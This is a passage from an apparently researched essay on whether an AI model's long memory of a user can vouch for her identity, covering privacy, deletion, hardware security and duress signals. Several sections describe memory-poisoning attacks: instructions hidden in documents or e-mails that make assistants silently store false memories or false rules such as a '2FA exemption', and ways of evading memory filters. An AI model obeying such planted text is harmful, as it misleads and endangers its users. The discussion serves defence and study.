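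Laboratory tests can't measure how often attacks on a provider succeed, but one breach could expose millions of users' memory stores at once. Attackers can also get user data without breaking into a server. Gwern cites a 2022 news report that Apple and Meta had given user data to hackers who took over police e-mail accounts and sent forged legal requests. Separating users' stores from one another doesn't prevent this, because the provider's own staff hand over the data.

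### False entries

An attacker who can add false entries to an assistant's memory may not need to read it. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) showed how to plant false memories through ordinary queries. The attacker added plausible reasoning steps to a query, and the agent stored them along with their false conclusion. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that earlier attacks assumed access to the memory or to the agent itself, which a real attacker would need the user's credentials to get. The objection is fair, but newer attacks need only a document that the user gives to the assistant.

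Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, hid instructions in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents. The instructions told the assistant to remember something false about its user. One language model drafted the wording and another explained why the drafts failed, until the researchers had a template that worked for many documents and false memories. They tested it on six models with 500 pairs, each combining a document with a false memory about the user's preferences, beliefs or persona. The table gives results for four of the models when they controlled their own memory.

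| Model | False memory stored, no defence | With improved instructions | After the attacker adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% |

The improved instructions told the model not to form memories from outside content. The last column shows the results against an attacker who had access to those instructions when designing his wording. Claude and Gemini resisted this attacker, but the instructions did little to protect Kimi.

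Pulipaka and colleagues also tested some of the successful attacks on live websites. The attacks worked in 24 of 25 cases on both ChatGPT and Claude, so the problem isn't confined to simulations. None of the tests involved vouching.

An attacker could defeat a vouch by planting answers to the quiz. For example, he could get Ana's assistant to remember that her first car was a Saab and then answer "Saab" himself. This is inefficient, because if the assistant chooses at random from 1,000 facts and he has planted 20 of them, each question has only a 2% chance of being about a planted fact. Pulipaka and colleagues found that invented personal attributes were among the harder things to plant.

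A false rule is more useful to him because the assistant has to retrieve it only once. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of a document that makes the assistant remember that its user "has been granted a 2FA exemption for 90 days", meaning the user can skip two-factor login. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, the memory software retrieved planted entries 90% to 98% of the time when a later request was on a related topic, and at most 18% of the time otherwise. A false rule about identity checks could therefore go unused for months, then be retrieved when someone asks the assistant to vouch for its user. The separate program from the previous section would ignore the rule because it takes its rules from the provider, not from memory.

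Ana's three years of genuine conversation might weaken the effect of one false entry without eliminating it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *MemoryDojo*, using GPT-5.6-Luna and five memory systems. Before the attack, they filled each memory with about 48 harmless conversations, or some 500 messages. They then added one malicious passage to something the agent read and watched its later tasks. The long history weakened the attack on every system. The attack affected no later tasks with Letta, but with Memora it still affected at least one in 45% of runs.

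Ana's history is much longer than 48 conversations, which may make a false entry even less likely to be retrieved. But the chance of retrieval depends mainly on how many other entries cover the same subject, and she has probably said little about identity checks. Yang and colleagues also found that false entries could multiply, because an agent that acted on one sometimes stored a record of what it had done. Several matching records can make an instruction look like an established habit.

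The user may see no sign of these attacks. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 108 cases in which a single e-mail is designed to alter a personal agent's memory without the agent mentioning it. *Bad Memory* (2026) found that a model may refuse to follow a planted instruction but still leave it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model can act on it. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that filters that inspect each memory before storing it work much less well when an attacker spreads the harm over several innocent-looking entries or makes it depend on a later trigger.

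A false entry can come from a true statement about someone else. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent reads a post that accurately describes a different user and stores the information as a fact about its own user. Checking who wrote the post doesn't reveal the problem. Errors also become established without an attacker. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found that assistants in simulated conversations repeated remembered values, including wrong ones, and that users confirmed them or left them uncorrected. If Ana's assistant misstates the price of the flat and she is too busy to correct it, her silence shouldn't count as confirmation.

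The earlier precaution of drawing quiz questions only from messages that Ana typed herself would exclude most of this, since she didn't type the e-mails and documents. The software would have to record which text she typed and which she pasted, and it would still accept anything a thief typed in her session.

### Histories that never happened

Besides attacking a real person's store, a fraudster can fill his own with the life of someone who doesn't exist. The quickest way is to use a memory import tool. Google's tool adds a pasted block of text with one click, and the text need not come from another assistant. With a language model, a fraudster could spend an afternoon writing three years of memories for Marta, a fictional nurse with a mortgage and a bad knee.

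A slower method is to have a bot chat as Marta for three years and then sell the account. If this cost $20 a month, an invented figure, the total would be $720, which is far too much for a forum login but cheap if it helps to obtain a $20,000 loan. One person could also run hundreds of such accounts at once. People sometimes spend years on a false identity. Gwern mentions Jia Tan, a name somebody used for more than two years while helping to maintain XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, before planting a backdoor in it.

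The buyer of Marta's account would get the password, the transcript and the bot. He could answer any question about her past, and if the bot wrote his replies he would also pass the style check, perhaps more reliably than Ana does. The assistant could correctly state that it had dealt with this user for three years. He couldn't use Marta's account to take over Ana's, because Ana's bank has her own assistant on record. The danger is to institutions that treat a long history as evidence that a new customer is a real person.

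Dated records would expose the pasted history but not the slow one. A provider could keep such records as follows.

1. When Ana sends a message, the software adds it to the end of a log with the time and the kind of login she used. It never changes earlier entries.
2. It calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the input changes. The input includes the previous fingerprint, so hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, messageᵢ, timeᵢ).
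3. The provider signs the new fingerprint.
4. Once a day, it publishes the latest fingerprint somewhere outside its control, such as an independent time-stamping service.

If someone alters a message from two years ago, its fingerprint and every later one change and no longer match the published ones. Without step 4, a dishonest provider could rewrite the log, recalculate all the fingerprints and sign them again.

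The log therefore shows that an entry existed by a certain day and that nobody has changed it since. It would show that Marta's three years of pasted memories all arrived on one afternoon. But a bot's messages would have correct dates spread over three years, and the log would record them just as it records Ana's. A false memory from a poisoned e-mail would also have a correct date and a valid signature. Once the provider identifies the e-mail, though, it can use the date to find all the entries from that session and stop relying on them.

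The provider can reconcile an append-only log with the user's right to delete things by deleting the message and keeping its fingerprint. When it creates each fingerprint, it should mix in a random number, then delete that number along with the message. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message, such as "yes, I'm pregnant", calculate its fingerprint and check whether it matches the one in the log.

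Evidence that a history is true has to come from outside the account. If Ana flew to Porto to see the flat, the airline sent her a booking confirmation, usually with a digital signature that shows which domain sent it. A bot that invents a flight can't forge that signature. It could still buy a cheap ticket, so this evidence doesn't rule out fraud, but it makes each fake person more expensive to create.

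### Restricting and locking the store

The provider could limit what the assistant retrieves. *HEAMS* (2026) tested memory systems on 729 tasks in which they should disclose some facts about a person and withhold others. Mem0, a popular system, leaked 50% of the forbidden facts. Another system, MilaMem, leaked 35%. A policy of recalling only what the task required reduced MilaMem's leaks to 17%, but also reduced the share of permitted facts it supplied from 63% to 57%. Even then, it leaked at least one forbidden fact in about a third of the tasks.

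That leaks too much for a bank's purposes. Where possible, an ordinary program should enforce the rule by refusing to search the store until someone has logged in, or by passing the model only the few items it needs for a quiz. Neither method would stop a thief using Ana's open session.

A separate store for identity evidence would also help. Schneier proposes keeping personal data apart from the AI systems that use it, so that security specialists can protect the data while AI companies work on the models. (He has a stake in the idea because he works on such a system at the company Inrupt.) Under his proposal, users could see who had accessed their data and when. Ana's store could hold the list of quiz questions, the samples of her typing and the record of her logins. Only the testing program would be able to read it, so a malicious weather tool could not reach it through the model.

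Yet the street where Ana nearly bought a flat would also remain in the ordinary memory, because the assistant needs it to help her with property. To keep that answer secret, the provider would have to remove it from the ordinary memory, and Ana would then have to explain the flat again whenever she wanted advice. The separation would work better for the typing samples and login records, which the assistant doesn't need in conversation.

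If the memories were encrypted with a key that only Ana holds, a thief who copied them from the provider's disks couldn't read them. This works for everyday use but not for account recovery. If she loses the phone that holds the key, the assistant can no longer read the memories it needs to recognise her. She could keep a spare key with her sister, but then she could log in with the spare and would hardly need the quiz. If the provider can unlock the memories for anyone who talks convincingly enough, the encryption no longer protects them from an impostor. The software must also decrypt the memories whenever it uses them, which exposes them to whoever controls the machine.

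Secure hardware deals with that last problem by providing a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that even its operator cannot look into. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the hardware encrypts the working memory with keys that the host system never has, and detects tampering. It also produces a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, which someone elsewhere can check against the manufacturer's certificates. Ana's software could check this measurement before sending anything. Her bank could use it to confirm that the program signing the vouch was the one independent auditors had examined.

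Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* describes a prototype that encrypts a chat from the user's computer to a model in secure hardware. A straightforward version ran 1.87 times slower than normal, but after optimisation the delay was 1% for models with more than 30 billion parameters.

The hardware also has weaknesses. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone inserts a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots. The secure processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, which lets the attacker extract secrets. The attacks require physical access, so the threat is a dishonest data-centre employee rather than a remote hacker. According to *TEE Anchor*, it is unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for a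 robust hardware fix.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation of server chips. The chip uses this secret to derive the key that signs its measurements, so an attacker who has the secret can produce a valid-looking certificate for software that isn't running. A bank would therefore need to know which model of processor produced a measurement, and stop accepting any model that someone had broken.

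Even perfect hardware would prove only which program had started. If that program lets a language model read Ana's e-mail, a malicious message can alter the assistant's memory of her as easily as it could on an unprotected machine.

### Sealed servers or a machine at home

Gwern thinks a personal model should run on sealed servers in a data centre. The user would connect over an encrypted link, check the hardware's measurement, and occasionally reinstall the software. In this design, the operator could not hand over the user's data even if asked, which would stop forged requests and most breaches.

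Buterin argues for keeping everything local instead. He would run the models and store the files on his own machine, with each program in its own sandbox. He worries that people are about to give up recent gains in privacy by "feeding your entire life to cloud-based AI".

Gwern calls local models a dangerous temptation, mainly because most people don't want to run servers and won't do it well. Home connections fail, houses burn down or flood, and a household can supply only limited electricity for a large model. Relatives and burglars can also get to a machine at home. This access matters most for vouching, because a partner is already the hardest impostor for a quiz to catch. Ana's partner could use the machine while she is abroad. Running the software locally doesn't stop hidden instructions either, and the agent in *From Assistant to Double Agent* ran locally.

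If the assistant ran on Ana's own computer, its vouch would be little more than her own word, an objection that Gwern doesn't raise. The bank can't see what the computer runs, so Ana, or anyone else who controls it, could edit the log and make the assistant sign whatever they liked. A home machine with secure hardware could prove which program it ran, but whoever has it would have plenty of time to attack it. Buterin's arrangement is therefore a poor way to convince a bank, though it is reasonable for keeping secrets from companies.

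One reader who replied to Gwern's essay on the forum LessWrong objected that an attacker who took over the servers could turn the user's defences against her. Another answered that secure hardware is hard to get right but feasible, and that competition among providers might improve it. The attacks on AMD's and other manufacturers' hardware support the first reader more than the second, although they don't show that a home computer would be safer.

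Gwern also expects a model trained on one person's values to resist planted instructions, because it would treat them as data and infer that its user had no reason to want them carried out. A third reader doubted this, arguing that attackers would switch from strange orders to false information about the model's own personality. That is a serious worry, because in the poisoning experiments false memories about a user's preferences were easy to plant in ordinary assistants. Nobody seems to have tested a model of the kind Gwern proposes.

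The two halves of Gwern's plan are also hard to combine. The hardware measures the software at launch, but the model would keep adjusting its weights as it read new text. After a month, the measurement would still identify the program but would not cover what the model had learned since launch, including anything from a poisoned e-mail. Ana's bank would do better to rely on a small signing program that doesn't learn, running in the sealed hardware beside the model. Its measurement would stay the same, and the bank could check it against a list of versions that auditors had approved.

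## Limiting what a vouch reveals about the user

Ana's bank only needs to know whether the person writing is its customer, but any vouch reveals more to several parties. The bank learns that she has an AI assistant and which company runs it. If it sees the quiz, it also learns about the flat in Porto. That company learns where she banks and when she was locked out. After a few years of vouching, it would have a dated list of the banks, clinics and websites she uses, which somebody could steal or demand in a lawsuit. Her father, whose illness is in her assistant's memory, has no control over any of this.

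### Memories the user did not choose

European law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examines data donated by 80 ChatGPT users who had exercised this right. The data included 2,050 saved memories, belonging to 65 of the users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories on its own initiative. The other 84 followed a message with a cue such as "remember" or "note that", so the 96% may include a few that users requested in other words.

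About 28% of the memories held personal data as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines it, such as names or economic details. About 7% held data of the kinds the law protects most strictly, usually health data, and more than half of the 65 users had at least one such entry. Psychological insights, mostly wishes and intentions, appeared in 52% of the memories. One example is a note that the user fears failure when making major career decisions.

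GPT-4o sorted the entries, and its labels for the legal categories matched those of human checkers only 73% of the time. The 28% figure probably understates how much the GDPR covers, because the law applies to any information about an identifiable person and every entry belongs to somebody's account.

GPT-4o rated 77% of the memory entries as stating or paraphrasing what the user had said, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as having little or no support. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", the assistant saved a memory that he likes Nirvana. That is harmless in a music recommendation, but an assistant shouldn't base a vouch on it.

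A vouch that relied on such entries would check Ana's identity using things she had mentioned to get help. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on AI agents that call outside tools, argues that permission to read a memory is not permission to pass it on. For instance, a postal address is appropriate to share for a delivery but not for a product-support request. By the same reasoning, Ana's assistant may remember the flat to advise her on a mortgage, but should ask her before using it to identify her.

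Ana can't easily check what information about her the assistant could use. In the audit *FORGETMENOT*, ChatGPT's memory page displayed 40% of the facts that researchers had given it about an invented person, but ChatGPT revealed 71% when asked directly. Gemini and Copilot displayed none. The separate identity store described earlier would help if Ana opted in and could read everything in it.

The assistant should also keep nothing from the quiz in its ordinary memory. In the simulations in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, assistants that consulted memory drew out more personal information about their users than those that did not, and the gap widened with each session. Telling the assistants not to state or presuppose personal details removed nearly all of the difference.

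### People who never agreed

Ana's memories are also about her partner, her father and the estate agent. The ten years of messages that Wellyanto and colleagues used to imitate their lead author involved 2,949 other people. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a user's Apple Messages. Sataua (2026) reported in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that one person can hand over years of conversations without permission from anyone else in them.

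The GDPR does not apply to what individuals do for purely personal purposes, so it does not stop Ana from discussing her father's illness with anyone she likes. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that this exemption puts such activity outside the GDPR's scope without granting permission for it, and they doubt that it would cover a research project. The exemption is very unlikely to cover a provider that sells vouches to banks.

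Instructing the model to protect other people's privacy is only partly effective. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) tested an agent that held profiles of two people and talked to one about the other. It disclosed things the other person had never said aloud on 47.5% of the relevant turns. A privacy instruction reduced this to 24.4%, and a strict one to 8.8%, but the strict one also made the agent refuse many questions it could have answered from public information. It would be safer to have an ordinary program exclude other people from the quiz, leaving questions that involve only the user, such as ones about a halved recipe or a corrected formula.

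### A vouch with six fields

The bank could get what it needs from a short form.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this the person registered under label 7F3A? | Keeps the bank from reading the answer more broadly |
| Answer | Yes, band B | Gives the result and its strength |
| Relying party | The bank's name | Keeps anyone else from using the vouch |
| One-time number | A random number from the bank | Keeps anyone from using it twice |
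| Expiry time | Five minutes from now | Limits the use of a stolen copy |
| Signature | Made by the provider's signing program | Reveals any change to the other fields |

The label is a random identifier that the bank and the provider agreed on when Ana registered her assistant. She would have a different one at each institution, so institutions couldn't use it to combine their records. The vouch leaves out her legal name because the bank already has it.

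Naming the relying party in the vouch prevents one kind of fraud. Suppose a fake travel site tells Ana to prove who she is and passes her the one-time number it just received from her bank. The resulting vouch names the travel site, so the bank rejects it. For this to work, the software must take the name from the site's web address, not from a name the site supplies.

Earlier sections gave reasons for telling the bank more, such as how many rounds the quiz took and which impostors the likelihood ratio covers. The provider can include these details in published definitions of the bands, so that the bank gets the detail it needs without a description of Ana's performance. Band B might mean a correct password and four right answers out of five in the first round, with a likelihood ratio of at least 50 against strangers and no claim about partners.

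If Ana fails the check, the form should read "no statement" instead of "no", because a failure is weak evidence of fraud. The form should also give no reason, since one such as "her writing has changed" could reveal to the bank that she is ill or grieving.

The provider should also allow only a fixed list of questions. One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but if a shop could ask whether Ana is over any age it chose, it could find her exact age between 18 and 81 with only six questions.

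The provider doesn't have to know which bank is asking. Ana's software could replace the bank's name with a hash of the name and a random number, and the provider would sign the hash. Ana would send the bank the random number so that it could check that the hash matches its name. But the provider couldn't warn her if the requester was a known fraudster. And on a hotel computer, the provider's own web page would probably do the hashing, so she would have to trust the provider not to read the bank's name.

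### Excerpts as proof

A signed excerpt from the user's messages shows only that the account contains those words, which is equally true when a thief is using it, though a bank employee might find the excerpt more convincing than "Yes, band B". Sharing the messages also makes them unsuitable for quizzing the user later.

The reader may infer more than the excerpt states. *InferPriv* (2026) considers recipients who ask only legitimate questions but draw conclusions from an assistant's replies. It counts any such inference about a sensitive matter as a privacy violation, since nobody can make the recipient forget it. If Ana's excerpt mentions moving a viewing because of her father's scan, the bank may wonder about her own health and future expenses. People also seem to dislike this kind of sharing in general. Participants in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) rated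 chat data as more sensitive than e-mail and objected to sharing it regardless of content, recipient or purpose, especially without consent.

One advantage of excerpts is that Ana could dispute them. If the assistant refuses to vouch because its notes have the wrong price for the flat, a bare "no statement" hides the mistake. The provider should therefore keep the questions and answers for a short time and show them to Ana only after she has logged in securely, so that whoever has just failed the test can't see them.

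### Proving something without showing it

Selective disclosure lets someone show one entry in a signed document and hide the others. Suppose a government office issues Ana a digital identity card with her name, address, date of birth and the entry "over 18". The office combines each entry with its own random number, calculates a hash of each combination, and signs the list of hashes. To buy wine, Ana sends the shop the signed list, the "over 18" entry and that entry's random number. The shop calculates the hash and checks that it is in the list. As in the message log, the random numbers keep the shop from guessing the hidden entries. But shops could track Ana if she showed the same list everywhere, so she needs a supply of fresh signed lists.

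A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ana wants to convince a colour-blind friend that the balls differ. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, her friend is convinced that the balls differ but doesn't know which one is red.

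For a memory store, the provider would first publish a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the contents without revealing them. The daily fingerprints from the previous section would work. A proof could then show that a particular program, run on the data matching that fingerprint, gave a particular result. For example, it could show that Ana had logged in with a security key on more than 500 days, without revealing which days or what she wrote.

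Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) compares a zero-knowledge proof to a doorman who checks people's IDs and tells the bartender only that they may come in. The comparison fits a vouch better, because the bartender has to trust the doorman, whereas anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof. The article also notes that such a system can show whether this was the same user without revealing who they are, which is all a continuity claim requires.

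A proof can show that a stated computation ran on committed data, but not that the data are true. Marta, the fictional nurse whose history a bot typed over three years, would pass the 500-day test if the bot's owner had used a security key.

Producing a proof also takes far more computing than the calculation it proves, so the method suits counting login days better than running a large language model. If the bank already trusts the provider's signing program, an ordinary signature gives it the same "yes" with less computing. Zero-knowledge proofs become more useful when Ana holds the memory herself and the bank has less reason to trust her software.

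### Whether deletion erases anything

Ana might prefer to delete memories so that a vouch can reveal less. According to OpenAI's help page, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and the option "Don't mention this again" leaves the source in place. To remove a fact, she has to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any file or connected app that contains it.

OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* says that deleted chats leave its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for de-identified data and legal requirements. Loeb & Loeb's article describes one such requirement, a federal court's order in The New York Times's copyright case to preserve chat logs that would otherwise have been deleted.

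*FORGETMENOT* tested deletion from the user's side. The researchers told five assistants about invented people, deleted the chats, and asked about each fact directly. They then deleted the saved memories too, as far as the controls allowed, and asked again after 48 hours. The table shows how often four of the assistants gave the right answer. In the second pair of columns, the facts came from pasted text containing cues such as "remember".

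| Assistant | Ordinary chats, memories kept | Ordinary chats, all deleted | Pasted text, memories kept | Pasted text, all deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |

The fifth assistant, Replika, still disclosed 13.4% and 17.8% after deletion. Copilot's results suggest that the same controls can work in one case and fail in another. The study used only two invented people and free accounts. Some deletions may also have been unfinished, since 48 hours is much less than the 30 days OpenAI allows itself. But a user would reasonably expect an assistant not to repeat a secret two days after deleting it.

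Deleting a message completely can still leave its content recoverable from other messages. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long fictional conversations, along with ordinary remarks from which a reader could work them out. For example, a contract names a firm, a filing names the firm's owner, and a dinner record names the owner's spouse. After the researchers deleted every message that stated a secret, a model given the remaining clues could still work it out in 85% to 99% of cases. Deleting ten more messages, chosen by a language model, left the secret recoverable in 39% to 76% of cases.

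The researchers planted eight clues for each secret, so these rates don't show how often it happens in real life. They tested research systems rather than commercial assistants. The assistants' own search found the clues much less often, so an assistant may seem to have forgotten something that a thief with the whole store could reconstruct.

### What erasing costs the user

A vouch gives Ana a reason not to delete anything. If she erases the year of her father's illness because she can't bear the assistant bringing it up, she also loses a year of quiz questions and writing samples. If the provider gives longer histories a higher confidence band, the deletion also weakens her vouch. The provider benefits from keeping data, so it would have little reason to correct this.

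The service can avoid most of the problem by relying on less data. The best quiz questions are about the last few days, so the assistant doesn't need the user's old conversations for the test. Dated login records can show that the account is three years old even after she has deleted every message, because the fingerprints survive without the text. These records still reveal when she was online, so she should be able to delete them too, though she would be choosing to give up that evidence of the account's age.

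Writing style is harder, because a reference needs a lot of text. The provider could reduce Ana's messages to numerical measurements and delete the originals. This would protect what she said, but it would leave a profile made specifically to recognise her. European law may treat this profile more strictly than the messages.

### When style becomes biometric data

Ana's saved memories are subject to data protection law whether or not she uses them for a vouch. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) explains that such memories typically sit in searchable storage, like a conventional database, so people's rights to see, correct and delete their data can apply. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, and California's privacy law covers the inferences a company draws to profile someone. Ana could demand a correction if the assistant recorded the wrong price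 for the flat.

The GDPR sets stricter rules for biometric data. It defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. It forbids using such data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

A chat log is not biometric data merely because it contains somebody's style, just as a photograph isn't until software measures the face. A profile of Ana's typing rhythm, built to confirm that she is at the keyboard, very probably is biometric data. Whether a profile of her phrasing qualifies is less clear. Writing is behaviour and the profile has the same purpose, but a check that lets through a quarter of strangers hardly confirms a unique identification. The case for applying the stricter rules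 grows stronger as the recognition improves. A careful provider would assume that they apply and ask for explicit consent, which must be freely given. If the vouch is Ana's only way back into her account, her consent may not count as free.

The EU may add an exception. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package* describes a proposal to allow such processing when it is necessary to confirm someone's identity and both the data and the means of verification stay under that person's sole control. The EU's data protection authorities welcomed the idea, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a later draft from the member states that would also require the processing to be necessary and proportionate. The proposal isn't yet law. White's *EU member states finalize Digital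 Omnibus negotiating stance* reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed their position and that negotiations would come next.

A style profile on the provider's servers would not meet the condition of sole control, though Jeremy Wright's design might, because it keeps everything on the user's device. But a bank has good reason to distrust a check that runs entirely on the customer's machine, so the exception would favour the arrangement that gives the bank the least assurance.

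### Memory in the user's hands

The case for user-held memory is broader than this exception. If the provider holds Ana's memory, she loses her standing when she changes assistants or the company closes. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's report from a workshop on a shared Human Context Protocol describes how a portable store could limit what each service receives. One component checks what the user has permitted, another selects the minimum needed for the task, and an append-only log records who accessed what. The store separates facts the user stated from a model's inferences. Schneier's requirements are similar and include letting people quickly grant and revoke access to any part of their data.

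In the workshop's example, a boy called Ethan moves to another state with his family, and his parent gives the new clinic access only to his vaccination record. The clinic can rely on the record because another licensed clinic supplied it. Ana's memories have no such source. She typed them herself, and a bank couldn't tell whether she had edited them later.

One remedy is for the provider to hand over the data and its signed daily fingerprints to Ana. Years later, her software could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a test ran on the unaltered record. The provider would vouch only for the dates and logins, and wouldn't learn where she banks. Nobody seems to have built this, and Ana would still need a backup in case she lost her phone.

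Earlier attempts to let users hold their own data have struggled. The Stanford report mentions stores modelled on Solid, the protocol Schneier is helping to extend, and attributes their problems to the difficulty of hosting them and the shortage of compatible services. It also acknowledges that the companies best placed to build rich memories benefit from keeping them locked in, and that someone has to decide who is liable when a wrong memory spreads from one service to another.

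Control over access also protects users less when the other party has more power. A lender could make a loan conditional on seeing a year of Ana's conversations, and a permission screen wouldn't help her much if she needed the money. Under the six-field format, the lender could ask only the questions on the provider's list. A store that can share anything would need the law or the protocol to set a similar limit on what a lender may request.

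## Planning for coercion

Ana can refuse a lender that makes a loan conditional on her conversations. Suppose instead that a man is standing beside her at the hotel computer and has told her to get back into her bank account and send him the money. She types her password, answers four questions out of five and writes much as she always does. The checks correctly identify her as Ana, but they can't show whether she is being coerced. She passes as often under threat as when she is free, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1, and a better quiz wouldn't change that.

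Coercers don't always need to pressure Ana herself. An employer, parent or partner who controls her account can pressure the assistant, and a government can give orders to the provider.

### Duress signals

Some burglar alarms accept two codes. Both switch off the siren, but the second also silently calls for help. This second code is a duress signal, a covert sign that the user is not acting freely. Clark and Hengartner, in *Panic Passwords*, worked out when such signals fail. They assumed the coercer knows how the system works and can see what the victim types. He can also make her log in several times, or make her write down every password she knows and pick one at random.

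Two codes work fairly well against a burglar because he wants to avoid any silent alarm. Forcing his victim to enter both codes guarantees an alarm, and picking one code at random still triggers it half the time.

A robber at a cash machine is harder to stop. If the panic PIN produces marked banknotes, he can make his victim use both PINs, since he needs only one clean withdrawal. Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account whenever somebody uses two different PINs within a short period, in either order. The robber can't tell from the lock which PIN was real, and he has to leave before it ends.

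An employer or an intrusive partner can wait for the lock to end, or shut the victim out at any time by making her enter both PINs. Clark and Hengartner thought that a victim facing someone this persistent would need an almost unlimited number of panic passwords, and a rule for producing them that she could apply while frightened. The simplest rule treats everything except the real password as a panic password, but then every typing error raises an alarm.

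Ana's case is like the cash machine case. The man needs her assistant to vouch for her once in a way the bank will act on, and he can make her keep trying until it does.

### What coercion resistance requires

Research on online voting uses a stricter standard, because a voter at home has no booth to protect her from her husband or her boss. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) uses a game to define a system as coercion-resistant if the coercer cannot tell whether the voter did what he demanded.

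1. The coercer chooses a voter.
2. A coin toss decides how she behaves. On heads, she gives him a fake voting key and secretly casts her own vote. On tails, she gives him her real key and does not vote.
3. The coercer casts whatever ballots he likes with the key, studies the published records and guesses how the coin fell.

They compare his success rate with that of an idealised coercer who cannot use the key and sees only the final totals. The system passes if the difference between the two rates, |P(real) − P(ideal)|, is negligible, meaning it shrinks extremely fast as the cryptographic keys get longer.

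The vote totals alone can reveal what a voter did. If the coercer knows that all 100 other voters will vote, he can tell from a count of 101 that she voted too. Her protection therefore depends on his uncertainty about what the others will do.

The fake key works because the authorities compare encrypted keys with an encrypted voter roll. They discard ballots cast with fake keys, and outsiders can't see which ones. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (Merino, Azhir and colleagues, 2024) reports a mock election, held in a suburban park in Boston, to test whether ordinary people could use such keys. Of the 120 participants who received both real and fake keys, 96% understood what the fake ones were for, but 10% voted with one by mistake. They had just watched an instructional video, and nobody was threatening them. Someone using a duress signal for the first time, years after choosing it, would probably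 do worse.

### Hiding a signal in a vouch

Ana could register two PINs, one for normal use and one for duress, and enter one each time she asks for a vouch. Both would produce a valid signature. The six-field form would gain a seventh field, present in every vouch, that says either "duress" or "no duress" and is encrypted so that only the bank can read it. The encryption would mix in a fresh random number, so that both messages look like random characters of the same length. The signing program would fill in the field without telling the language model which PIN she used, because a coercer could otherwise ask the model.

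Up to this point the vouch works like a fake voting key. But unlike a coercer who can't tell whether an individual ballot counted, the man in the hotel can see whether the money arrives. The bank would have to show him the account as usual, accept the transfer and then hold it. It would also have to hold some transfers by customers who are in no danger, or a hold would prove that Ana had given the signal. These extra holds would create the uncertainty that Juels and colleagues found necessary.

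A coercer who can read Ana's screen and her memory store is a much bigger problem. Juels and colleagues assume that the voter receives her key in private, and they specify in a footnote that the coercion takes place remotely, so the coercer is not constantly looking over her shoulder or monitoring her hard drive. A partner at home can do both. He can find the conversation if Ana asks her assistant how duress PINs work, or the e-mail if the bank confirms her choice that way. He can also assume that she has two PINs and demand both.

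*The New Relationship Minefield* (Haupt, 2026) describes people discovering painful secrets in their partners' AI chats. If Ana has been asking her assistant how to leave, her partner can learn that from the chat history too.

The design could protect her from a scammer on the telephone, who learns only what she tells him, and from the man in the hotel until he loses patience with the bank. It fails the voting researchers' test against a partner with full access, although it might still help if she set up the PIN alone at a bank branch and never mentioned it to the assistant.

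### Guessing that the user is afraid

An assistant could also look for signs of fear, such as clipped sentences or an unusual request at an unusual hour, and quietly refuse to vouch. A commenter in an online discussion titled *Using procedural memory to thwart "rubber-hose cryptanalysis"* (beating a secret out of someone) doubts that any system could distinguish duress from ordinary stress for everyone. The commenter imagines a cash machine that stops working when its customers are in a hurry and really need the money.

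The arithmetic supports this doubt. As an invented example, a provider might receive 100,000 requests for a vouch in a year, 10 of them from people under duress.

| Method | Coerced users it flags | Willing users it flags | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that catches 80% and wrongly flags 2% | 8 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| Detector that catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
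| Duress PIN that half the coerced users enter, and 1 in 10,000 others enter by mistake | 5 | 10 | 33% |

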